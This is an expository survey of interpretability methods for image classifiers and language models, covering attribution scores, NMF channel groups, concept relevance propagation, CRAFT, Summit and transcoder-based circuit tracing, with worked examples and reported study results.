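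The same thing may happen in GoogLeNet. Hamblin and colleagues compared the top images of 20 random units in each layer. The images that activated the units most were almost all different from unit to unit in every layer. The images with the largest total of positive and negative contributions overlapped much more in deep layers, as expected if superposition caused part of the cancelling. A green cell in a deep layer is therefore a reason to look at the individual channels, but it may be a side effect of how the network stores its features.

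### The missing link between detector and place

Together, the spatial and channel views still don't show which channel contributed at which position. For example, a layer might have two positions, the dog's head and the lawn, and two channels, one for floppy ears and one for grass. In one network, the ear channel contributes 1 only at the head, and the grass channel contributes 1 only on the lawn. In another network, the positions are swapped. Each position and each channel totals 1 in both networks, so each view is the same for both.

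A contribution map for each channel restores the link between channels and positions, but the viewer has to look through hundreds of maps. Grouping channels with the positions where they are active together is more compact.

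## Views that show which detector mattered and where

The neuron scores of mixed4d show which detector mattered at which position, a link that the spatial and channel views lose, but there are too many scores to read. Many of the neurons are redundant. Over a dog's head, for example, the channels for ears, snouts and fur tend to be active together, and many other channels are barely active anywhere. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this redundancy to replace the neurons with a handful of groups. Later methods trace a single channel back to the pixels, or learn groups of channels from thousands of images.

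### Groups of neurons in one photograph

To find the groups, a program flattens the activations of mixed4d into a table with 196 rows, one per position, and 528 columns, one per channel. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then approximates the table as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A[x,y,c]\approx\sum_{g}S_g[x,y]\,D_g[c],\qquad S_g\ge 0,\; D_g\ge 0.$$

$D_g$ gives the weight of each channel in group $g$, and $S_g$ gives the group's strength at each position. Six groups take 6 × (196 + 528) = 4,344 numbers. The program optimizes an image for the direction $D_g$ to visualize the group, and overlays $S_g$ on the photograph as a heatmap to show where the group was active.

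NMF allows no negative values, so the groups can only add to one another. A factorization without this constraint would reproduce the activations more accurately with the same number of groups. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses NMF anyway because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful, a judgement based on experience rather than measurement.

A group's score for class $k$ is gradient times activation, applied to the part of the layer that the group describes:

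$$C_k^{(g)}=\sum_{x,y,c}S_g[x,y]\,D_g[c]\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A[x,y,c]}.$$

A notebook for Lucid applies this to mixed4d for a photograph of a dog and a cat. It numbers the six groups from left to right by where each is most active in the photograph. The table's last column gives each group's score for the difference between the two logits, calculated before rounding.

| Group | Labrador retriever | Tiger cat | Difference |
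|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.75 | −0.51 | 4.25 |
| 2 | 3.76 | −0.31 | 4.07 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.98 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −0.53 | 1.18 | −1.71 |
| 6 | −2.12 | 0.77 | −2.89 |

Groups 1 and 2, on the left, provide most of the evidence for the dog, while groups 5 and 6, on the right, favour the cat. Group 4 supports both classes about equally, so it barely helps distinguish them, even though it would rank third in a list of evidence for "tiger cat". It may respond to something the two animals share, such as fur, which a viewer could check by looking at its picture.

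The difference also changes how to interpret group 3. This group lowers the Labrador logit, so a viewer who saw only that score would count it against the dog. But it lowers the tiger cat logit more, so it favours the Labrador over the cat. Group 6 favours the cat mostly by lowering the Labrador logit.

All twelve scores are linear estimates, and the notebook computes them with the ordinary gradient, without smoothing the effects of max pooling. With only six groups, exact measurements take little computation. For each group, a program can subtract that group's part from the activations, set any negative results to zero and rerun the later layers.

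Like a channel's activation heatmap, $S_g$ shows where the group was active, not where it affected the class. The program can instead multiply $S_g[x,y]$ by $\sum_c D_g[c]\,\partial z_k/\partial A[x,y,c]$ at each position. The products form a contribution map whose values sum to the group's score. Six such maps fit on one screen.

The groups have two other limitations. All the channels in a group share one map, so if the program puts ears and snouts in the same group, the viewer can't tell which was where. The designer can ask for more groups, but then has more to display. The groups also apply to only one photograph, so what a viewer learns about group 4 won't carry over to group 4 of the next photograph.

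### Choosing what to factorize

NMF reproduces the largest numbers in its table most accurately, so what its groups describe depends on which table it factorizes. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests factorizing the activations to show what the network detected, the gradients to show what would change its output, or the attributions to show what caused the current output. A designer can also combine these goals.

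The floppy ear channel described earlier was more active on a folded cushion than on the dog's ear, but it affected the Labrador logit only at the ear. The cushion therefore has the larger entry in a table of activations and could get its own group, but it drops out of a table of attributions, where its entry is zero.

Attributions can be negative, so using NMF on them requires separating the positive and negative values first, as one interface for a game-playing agent did. The resulting groups also depend on the target, so comparing two classes would take two sets of groups or one set made from the difference between the logits.

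Groups made separately for two layers may not fit together. For example, an earlier layer might have one fur group that covers both animals, while mixed4d has separate groups for the dog and the cat. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* makes the earlier groups compatible with the later ones in three steps:

1. Estimate how much each earlier neuron contributed to each of the $N$ later groups.
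2. Split the neuron's activation into $N$ entries, in proportion to the absolute values of those contributions. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and contributes 3 to one group and −1 to another, its entries are 3 and 1.
3. Factorize the wider table, which now has $N$ columns per channel, and add each channel's columns back together.

Fur on the dog and fur on the cat now fall mostly in different columns, so the factorization tends to put them in separate groups. A drawback of using absolute values is that a neuron that suppresses a later group counts the same as one that supports it. The article presents the method as tentative and says a better one may replace it.

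### A heatmap for each channel

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, keep the channels separate and make a pixel heatmap for each important one. Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), extends layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the logit and distributes it backwards through the network. Suppose unit $j$ computes the weighted sum $z_j=\sum_i a_iw_{ij}$ and has received relevance $R_j$ from the layers above. It passes on to each input $i$ the share

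$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j.$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to the sum and $R_j=2$, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. An input's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from all the units above it, so total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same scores as gradient times activation. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so a relevance of 1 is split into shares of 30 and −29. Researchers therefore use modified rules in practice, and CRP works with those too.

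CRP adds a mask to the backward pass. At a chosen layer, the program sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, then continues down to the pixels:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}^{(c)}=\begin{cases}\dfrac{a_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j & \text{if unit } j \text{ belongs to channel } c,\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The resulting heatmap shows only the relevance that flowed through channel $c$, and its values sum to that channel's total relevance. The heatmaps of all the channels in a layer like mixed4d add up to the ordinary heatmap. In the cushion example, the floppy ear channel would have no relevance at the cushion, so its heatmap would mark only the ear.

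One CRP example is a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary heatmap highlights mainly the head. CRP locates a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel there, but it also finds two channels for dots on the bird's torso, and the dotted texture is the most relevant feature. The researchers named the channels by interpreting example images, which they selected by relevance to the prediction. A viewer with only the ordinary heatmap would probably have concluded that the classifier recognized the bird by its head.

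### Watermarks and buttons

Summing a channel's heatmap over one region shows how much of the channel's relevance came from that region. Achtibat and colleagues did this for a photograph of a safe that a version of VGG-16 had classified. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where there was a watermark. The most relevant channels in that band responded to white strokes in written characters. The researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and found that these channels helped the classifier but did not decide its answer, so it must also have used other features to recognize the safe.

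They then searched for other classes that relied on one of these channels, 361. It was relevant to "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", whose images contained similar watermarks. It also helped the model recognize a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, so deleting the channel could harm classes that use it legitimately. Neither the channel's picture nor a single heatmap would have revealed both uses.

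Another experiment examined four channels that respond to buttons and have partly similar activation maps on the same photograph. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance, the channel for keyboard keys had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For "laptop computer", the pattern was almost reversed. An interface that merged channels with similar activations could therefore hide a distinction that the network uses. NMF groups made from activations carry the same risk.

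### Testing the heatmaps on people

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether people can use these explanations. They trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and asked participants to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. Each of five groups of 25 people saw one kind of explanation. The table shows the results for three of the groups; guessing would give 50%.

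| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP heatmaps with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP did best, but its users still said the border mattered in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no effect. They also gave the lowest ratings for clarity. People who saw integrated gradients reported the highest confidence, about 77%, but did little better than guessing, so confidence is a poor measure of how well an interface works.

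The CRP group saw example images as well as heatmaps, so the study doesn't show how much the heatmaps helped on their own. Participants also knew which flaw to look for, while someone inspecting a real classifier usually doesn't. Achtibat and colleagues write that they chose 25 people per group so that the differences would be statistically significant. If they chose the number after seeing some of the results, the significance tests are too optimistic.

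### Concepts shared by a whole class

NMF can also produce groups that stay the same from one photograph to the next. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the rows of the table. Each row now holds the channel activations for one image crop, averaged over the crop. The crops come from many images that the network assigned to a class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to describe what the network treats as a member of the class. NMF then finds a set of channel patterns, called concepts, and the amount of each concept in every crop.

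For a new photograph, the program keeps the concepts fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce the photograph's activations. A viewer can learn what a concept means from the crops that contain the most of it, or from a feature visualization of its channel pattern.

Averaging over the crop removes the positions, so CRAFT has to recover them separately. It computes the derivative of each concept's amount with respect to each pixel. The amounts come from an optimization, so this derivative has no simple formula, and CRAFT derives it from the conditions that hold at the optimum. Existing heatmap methods can then show which pixels led the network to detect the concept. Unlike a CRP heatmap, this map doesn't show how the concept affected the class.

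CRAFT measures that effect with a Sobol index. The program repeatedly multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, and records the output $Y$. The index of concept $i$ is the share of the output's variance that involves the concept, alone or in combination with others:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid \mathbf{m}_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)},$$

where $\mathbf{m}_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. If the output is a simple sum and two concepts contribute 3 and 1, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. Contributions of 3 and −1 give the same indices. The index therefore includes interactions, which gradient times activation misses, but loses the sign.

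In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap didn't explain the mistake. The two most influential concepts were dirt, which appears in many photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear while shovelling snow. In the maps, the ski pants concept appeared on the astronaut's legs.

Fel and colleagues measured how well explanations helped people learn to predict a classifier's answers on new images. They divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

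| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Results from the husky task, where participants tried to discover a classifier's bias, directly support combining the two kinds of information. Concepts alone and a heatmap alone helped about equally, and concepts with maps helped more than either. In the leaves task, adding maps to the concepts helped little. In the fox task, which used difficult misclassifications, participants did worse with any of these explanations than with none.

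The choice of layer also matters, because images of the same class become more alike towards the end of a network and separate concepts can merge. CRAFT can split an unclear concept by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorizing their activations in an earlier layer. To test the sub-concepts, Fel and colleagues showed people five crops and asked which one didn't belong. Accuracy rose from 61% to 67% for 37 laypeople and from 70% to 75% for 36 machine learning experts, but the rise among experts was not statistically significant.

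NMF can have several solutions for the same table, so another run may produce different concepts. Fel and colleagues saw little variation between runs but cannot guarantee this. The method also needs many images of the class. Some concepts remain hard to name even with pictures, so viewers may see what they expect to see.

### The LENS catalogue

LENS is a website that applies this method to all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. Each class's page shows its ten most important concepts, each with a feature visualization, a set of crops and an importance score. A score of 30% means the concept contributes 30% of the summed logits of all images classified as that class. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art and the cup's handle, which the site describes as a bias.

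The site uses the network's last layer before the logits, where contribution scores are exact, but the concepts reproduce the activations only approximately. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) used this layer of a ResNet-50 to compare NMF with principal component analysis, which allows negative values, and k-means, which assigns every crop to a single concept.

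| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Change between subsets of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.08 |

Lower is better in both columns. NMF is almost as accurate as principal component analysis and much more stable, which supports using it for a catalogue. But an error of 0.57 means the concepts miss a large part of the activations, and that part may also affect the logit.

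The same paper scores the concepts for each image separately, which shows how the concepts behind the network's predictions vary within a class. For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time. The network also classified an orange as a lemon because of the orange's peel.

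Older optimization methods fill images with fine noise when applied to modern networks, so LENS uses the method from *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023). The method represents an image as a sum of waves, fixes each wave's strength at its average in real photographs, and optimizes only how the waves line up.

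In a study with 174 people, these pictures helped participants predict which of two partly covered photographs would activate an output unit more strongly. The older pictures were not significantly better than no pictures. The study tested classes, not concepts, and cautions that a realistic picture need not be a good explanation.

LENS shows a fixed set of concepts for each class, but it doesn't show where those concepts occur in a photograph the viewer chooses. To see that, the viewer would need to run CRAFT and make its maps.

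### Modes of contribution

CRAFT finds concepts in the activations and then scores them, so a concept can be prominent without affecting the class. CODEC, the method introduced in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026), instead starts by computing how much each channel contributed to the top logit. It then finds combinations of channels, called modes, that contribute together across many images.

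For ResNet-50, they ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation images through the network and scored the hidden neurons by integrated gradients. They integrated along the path the activations take as the image fades in, which gives the score Dhamdhere and colleagues called conductance. They summed each channel's contributions over all positions, kept the positive part and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting table of channels and images. Each mode the autoencoder learned is a list of non-negative channel weights, and only a few modes are active for each image. The modes explained about 85% of the variance in the contributions, averaged over layers.

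In every layer examined, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, so an interface can account for more of the result with a short list of channels. In middle layers, modes made from contributions also matched individual classes better than modes made from activations, although the method never used the class labels.

Melander and colleagues tested the modes by changing the network. For each class, they found the mode that best matched it and removed the channels with the largest weights. For the black widow spider, removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognize black widows accurately but little else. Across classes, these effects took fewer channels with modes made from contributions than with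 modes made from activations. These tests are stronger evidence than a resemblance between pictures because they show what the channels do as a group.

To show where a mode acts, they trace its effect back to the pixels of one image. For mode $m$ and pixel value $x_i$, the map is

$$M_i=x_i\sum_{c\in m}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_{c,p}}\,\frac{\partial h_{c,p}}{\partial x_i},$$

where $y$ is the class output and $h_{c,p}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $p$. Like a CRP heatmap, it includes only effects that pass through the chosen channels. Two modes associated with violins highlighted shiny wood and hands, and they highlighted similar things in images of other classes.

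Melander and colleagues compute the map from the gradient at the actual image to save computing time, although their method finds its modes with integrated gradients. They derive a version of the map that matches the integrated scores exactly, but don't use it for their pictures. In a saturated network, a mode could therefore have a high score and an almost blank map.

Scoring the images took 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours with a method based on a single gradient. Training the autoencoder took minutes per layer. Once trained, the modes apply to every image, as a transcoder's features do.

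Because the modes contain only positive contributions, they can't show evidence against a class, such as group 6 in the photograph of the dog and the cat. The method also sums over positions before the decomposition, so two detectors can share a mode even if they are always active in different parts of the image. It worked less well on a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and exchanges information among them. Removing channels from this network affected the chosen class less selectively, perhaps because adding up contributions over patches doesn't suit how such a network organizes its features.

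## Attribution between layers and graphs of visualized features

Scoring detectors against a class logit can show that a floppy ear detector in mixed4d supported "Labrador retriever", but not which earlier detectors activated it. Scoring the earlier detectors against the ear detector can show this. Repeating the step for other detectors produces a graph of how the network computed its output, with a picture of what each detector responds to at its node.

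### Following a channel down and up

A later unit computes a weighted sum $h$ before applying its rectifier. The score of an earlier neuron is its activation times the gradient of $h$, instead of the logit, with respect to that activation.

A backward pass starts at $h$ and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. It computes the derivative of $h$ with respect to every neuron in every earlier layer, so one pass is enough to score them all. The scores of two layers shouldn't be added, because much of what the earlier layer contributes reaches $h$ through the later one.

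Using the weighted sum as the target also avoids most of the path dependence between adjacent layers, and it can explain why a unit is inactive. The gradient of an inactive unit's output is zero, but its weighted sum still shows which earlier detectors kept it below its threshold.

Explaining all 528 channels of mixed4d takes one backward pass per channel. One directional derivative is enough to find what a single channel supports in later layers, and it also takes only one to get a position's scores for all 1,000 classes.

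*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows attribution in both directions in one interface. When a user clicks on a channel's picture, the diagram shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supported most. In a companion diagram for positions, pointing at a cell in one layer highlights the related cells in the others.

Following the strongest link at each step can lead to the wrong detector. The floppy ear channel described earlier was active on both a dog's ear and a folded cushion, but it affected the Labrador logit only at the ear, where the gradient was 0.4. Suppose a fold detector in an earlier layer contributes 4 to this channel at the cushion and 0.5 at the ear, while a fur detector contributes 2 at the ear only. Summed over positions, the fold detector contributes 4.5 and the fur detector 2. A user who clicks from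 "Labrador retriever" to the ear channel and then to its top contributor therefore arrives at the fold detector, which barely affected the Labrador logit.

To avoid this, the program can weight each position of the ear channel by its effect on the logit before running the backward pass. The fold detector then scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and the fur detector scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Concept Relevance Propagation applies the same restriction when it traces only the relevance that flows through one channel.

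### Summit: one graph for a whole class

*SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) is an interface that shows how GoogLeNet represents a class across many images. It covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and uses the dataset's 1.2 million images. For each class, it draws an "attribution graph" whose nodes are channels from the network's nine modules.

The program ranks a layer's channels by their maximum activation over all positions of an image and keeps the top ones until they account for 3% of the layer's total. In mixed4d, this selects at most 15 of the 528 channels. The program then counts how many images of the class each channel was selected for.

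The links come from the convolution itself. A channel's weighted sum is a sum of maps, one for each channel in the previous layer:

$$Y_j=\sum_i X_i * K_{ij},$$

where $X_i$ is the activation map of input channel $i$ and $K_{ij}$ is the slice of the filter that connects it to channel $j$. Hohman and colleagues use the maximum of the map $X_i * K_{ij}$ as the influence of $i$ on $j$. For each image and each receiving channel, the program records the five strongest inputs, and the weight of a link is the number of images in which it made this list. A link that passes through one of GoogLeNet's narrow intermediate layers gets the smaller of the two values along the route.

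The full graph still has thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of links. To reduce it, Hohman and colleagues use Personalized PageRank, an algorithm that scores nodes by how often a random walker would visit them. The walker usually follows a link, favouring heavier ones, and sometimes jumps to a channel that was often selected for the class. They keep the highest-scoring channels in each layer.

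The interface shows each channel as a feature visualization, drawn larger when more images selected that channel, and can also show dataset examples. The rows run from mixed3a at the bottom to mixed5b at the top, and thicker lines mark more frequent links. In the graph for the tench, a kind of fish, channels for scales, people and fish link to a "hands holding fish" channel. In mixed5a, "strawberry" has a few large channels, while "drum" has many small ones, which suggests that the network recognizes a drum from a combination of several objects.

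The influence score resembles gradient times activation, since each value in the map $X_i * K_{ij}$ is the exact contribution of channel $i$ to one weighted sum. The difference is in taking the maximum. Suppose two input channels contribute to channel $j$ at two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Influence in Summit | Gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input channel 1 | 3 | −4 | 3 | −4 |
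| Input channel 2 | −5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Weighted sum of channel $j$ | −2 | 2 | | |
| Activation of channel $j$ | 0 | 2 | | |

Channel $j$ is active only at position 2, where channel 1 reduced its activation by 4. Gradient times activation, with the total activation of channel $j$ as the target, gives channel 1 a score of −4. Summit gives channel 1 an influence of 3, taken from a position where channel $j$ was inactive. Summit can't give a positive influence to a channel that only inhibits others.

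Summit also does not use the class logit in its calculation. It selects channels by how active they are, but activity was a poor predictor of the effect of ablation in Dhamdhere and colleagues' tests on GoogLeNet. Summit's graph shows that the hands channel is often active on photographs of tench. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the "tench" prediction depends on the hands, but showing this would require ablating the channel.

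### Diagrams of the weights

The weights are the same for every image, so a diagram of them shows what a detector responds to in general. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes how to draw one. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four axes: two for relative position, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. Choosing one input channel and one output channel leaves a small grid of weights, which shows where the input pattern should appear relative to the centre of the output pattern. A feature visualization at each end of the link shows what that channel responds to.

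A program can also optimize a single image for the weighted combination of all input channels at one relative position. Doing this at every position for a car detector in GoogLeNet produces a grid of images with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

A weight's contribution depends on the activation it multiplies. A large weight from the wheel detector contributes nothing on a photograph without wheels. A weight diagram therefore can't explain a particular classification, but it can show which links could matter on other images.

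For layers further apart, Voss and colleagues multiply the weights of successive layers and ignore the non-linearities in between. These "expanded weights" help to skip GoogLeNet's narrow intermediate layers, whose channels often respond to several unrelated things. They can also reveal simpler patterns. For example, one unit in mixed3b combines several detectors that distinguish black and white from colour, and its expanded weights show that together they detect a lack of colour in the centre.

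Expanded weights fail when the non-linearity is essential. GoogLeNet's boundary detectors respond to a change from fine to coarse texture in either direction. A simplified version is

$$h=\text{ReLU}(f-g)+\text{ReLU}(g-f),$$

where $f$ and $g$ measure fine texture on the left and right. Without the rectifiers, the two terms cancel and every expanded weight is zero, as if the detector ignored texture. On an image with $f=3$ and $g=1$, however, gradient times activation gives contributions of 3 and −1, which sum to the correct output of 2. On the mirror image, the signs are reversed. The links between distant layers therefore depend on the image, which is a reason to draw a separate graph for each input.

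### Making the links linear with transcoders

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw such graphs for transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. An attention block copies information between token positions, in proportions called the attention pattern. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each position separately.

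Links between distant units in such a network are highly non-linear, and many single neurons respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder addresses both problems. It takes the input $\mathbf{x}$ of an MLP block and predicts the block's output as

$$\mathbf{z}=\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}=W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

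Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ is a feature. Its encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector determines what it adds to the residual stream. Training favours having only a few features active at once. A sparse autoencoder also finds sparse features, but it only describes the activations at one point, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP. A link between two autoencoder features may therefore still have to pass through the non-linear MLP.

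Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. This shortens the graphs because a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. On one prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 links, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder.

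The only remaining sources of non-linearity are the attention patterns and the normalization steps, which divide each vector by a measure of its size. The method runs the original model on the prompt, records both, and holds them fixed. It also records the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and adds this error back as a constant. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

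In this model, the contribution of an active feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,\mathbf{d}_s^{\top}J\,\mathbf{e}_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $\mathbf{d}_s$ is its decoder vector and $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J$ describes how a change to the residual stream at the source reaches the target, either directly or through the frozen attention. A cross-layer feature has one such term for each layer it writes to. Before the rectifier, the value of $t$ is the sum of all its incoming contributions plus a constant.

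Each link's score is again gradient times activation. In the 2018 interface, the score was a linear estimate of a non-linear effect, but here each link is exactly linear because the method has replaced or frozen everything non-linear between the two features. How well the links describe the original network then depends on how well the replacement represents it.

### Pruning and exploring the graph

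Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To find the important nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every link and scale the links into each node so that they sum to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence of one node on another over paths of any length is an entry of

$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I.$$

The program keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. Its default settings remove about nine in ten nodes and reduce the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The table shows this trade-off for one prompt. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from displayed features rather than from errors or deleted nodes.

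| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Because the calculation uses absolute values, two paths that cancel each other both count as influential. Features with a suppressing effect therefore stay in the graph, but a node's rank doesn't show whether removing the node would change the answer.

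In the interface, a user clicks a node to see its strongest inputs and outputs, much as in the 2018 diagrams. Each node has text excerpts instead of an optimized picture. The excerpts range from those that activate the feature strongly to those that activate it weakly, with the active tokens highlighted. The interface also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses most. For addition problems, each feature has a plot of its activation for all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers used these plots to correct several labels that they had got wrong from text excerpts alone.

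Users group similar features by hand into "supernodes". In one example, a small 18-layer model is given the letter N and has to complete the acronym for an invented organization, the National Digital Analytics Group. Its graph contains features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which feed features that promote the matching initials. Those features feed another that promotes "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of a word's features in the original model, the features for that word's initial became weaker, as expected from the graph.

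Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making these graphs and a website, Neuronpedia, for exploring them. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, added open-source code for training cross-layer transcoders. They trained one for a language model with about a billion parameters in 17 hours on eight GPUs. Their interface also lets users change the activation of a whole group of features and see the effect.

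### Errors and tests of the replacement

Each recorded transcoder error appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so influences can't be traced back past it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, had a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token. On unusual inputs, most nodes can be error nodes. When Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the refusal back to them.

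The replacement model can match the original's output without working the same way. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers, so a single link in the graph is more trustworthy than a long path.

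*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) directly tested a path in the graph by studying how Qwen-3 language models choose between "a" and "an". For a sentence about someone who handles financial records, the graph contained a feature for "accountant" that fed another feature promoting "an". On sentences where a model had failed to choose "an", multiplying features for words like "accountant" by five greatly improved its performance. When the researchers held all other features fixed, leaving only the direct effect, the change helped about as often as it hurt. The improvement therefore depended partly on the intermediate features, as the graph indicated.

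### What freezing hides

A graph computed with frozen attention shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to that position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appears earlier, but it leaves out the interesting step, in which the model finds the name by attending to what followed the earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

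Freezing attention patterns can also make a predicted effect too small. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, attention passes on 0.6 of what is at its position, and its decoder vector matches the target's encoder vector with a strength of 1.5. Its link is 2 × 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.8. A second feature at the same position contributes 0.6 through the same attention. If the first feature also caused the attention to that position, removing it might reduce the proportion passed on from 0.6 to 0.1, which would reduce the second feature's contribution to 0.1. The target would then lose 1.8 + 0.5 = 2.3 instead of the predicted 1.8. Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed in their interventions, so those tests couldn't detect this error.

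*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains the attention patterns themselves in terms of features and adds the result to the graph. This is difficult because attention depends on the contents of two positions at once, so credit must be assigned to pairs of features. With a hundred active features at each position, each pair of positions has 10,000 feature pairs to consider. Draye and colleagues still list frozen attention as a limitation of their library.

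A graph describes a single input, because the active features and attention patterns change from one input to another. Only the part of a link that runs straight through the residual stream keeps the same weight, which is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. These fixed weights correspond to the weight diagrams for GoogLeNet, but they are hard to interpret because millions of features share one residual stream, and some pairs have large weights even though they are never active together.

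Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together on real text. More of the top links then made sense, but this weighting hides inhibition, because a feature that reliably switches another off is rarely active at the same time as it. The graph for a single prompt can also miss inhibition, since by default it shows only active features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The researchers found this by comparing questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan with questions about an invented Michael Batkin.

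### Tracing from an image to a word

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B, a model that answers questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into 256 tokens, which a 34-layer transformer processes together with the text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each transformer layer and used the same formula for the links. One graph takes about 20 minutes to compute on a single graphics processor.

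To interpret a feature, a user looks at the images and texts that activate it most. In text, the active tokens are easy to highlight, but an image token doesn't correspond neatly to one patch of the picture. The interface therefore multiplies the attention patterns of the encoder's last few layers and overlays a heatmap of where the encoder attended for that token. These maps sometimes miss the relevant region. General example images were not always enough to identify a feature. Adding 30 photographs of sea otters made the features in a sea otter graph much easier to identify.

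For an image of Mars and the words "This is the planet", the graph connects visual features for planets to a feature that combines the look of Mars with its name. It also contains features for space shuttles, although none appears in the image. In the main intervention, Yang and colleagues suppressed the visual features for Mars and switched on the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the answer changed to Earth. This supports the graph for that example, but they report no success rates. They also ran the interventions on the model with its MLPs replaced by transcoders, so the original model might respond differently.

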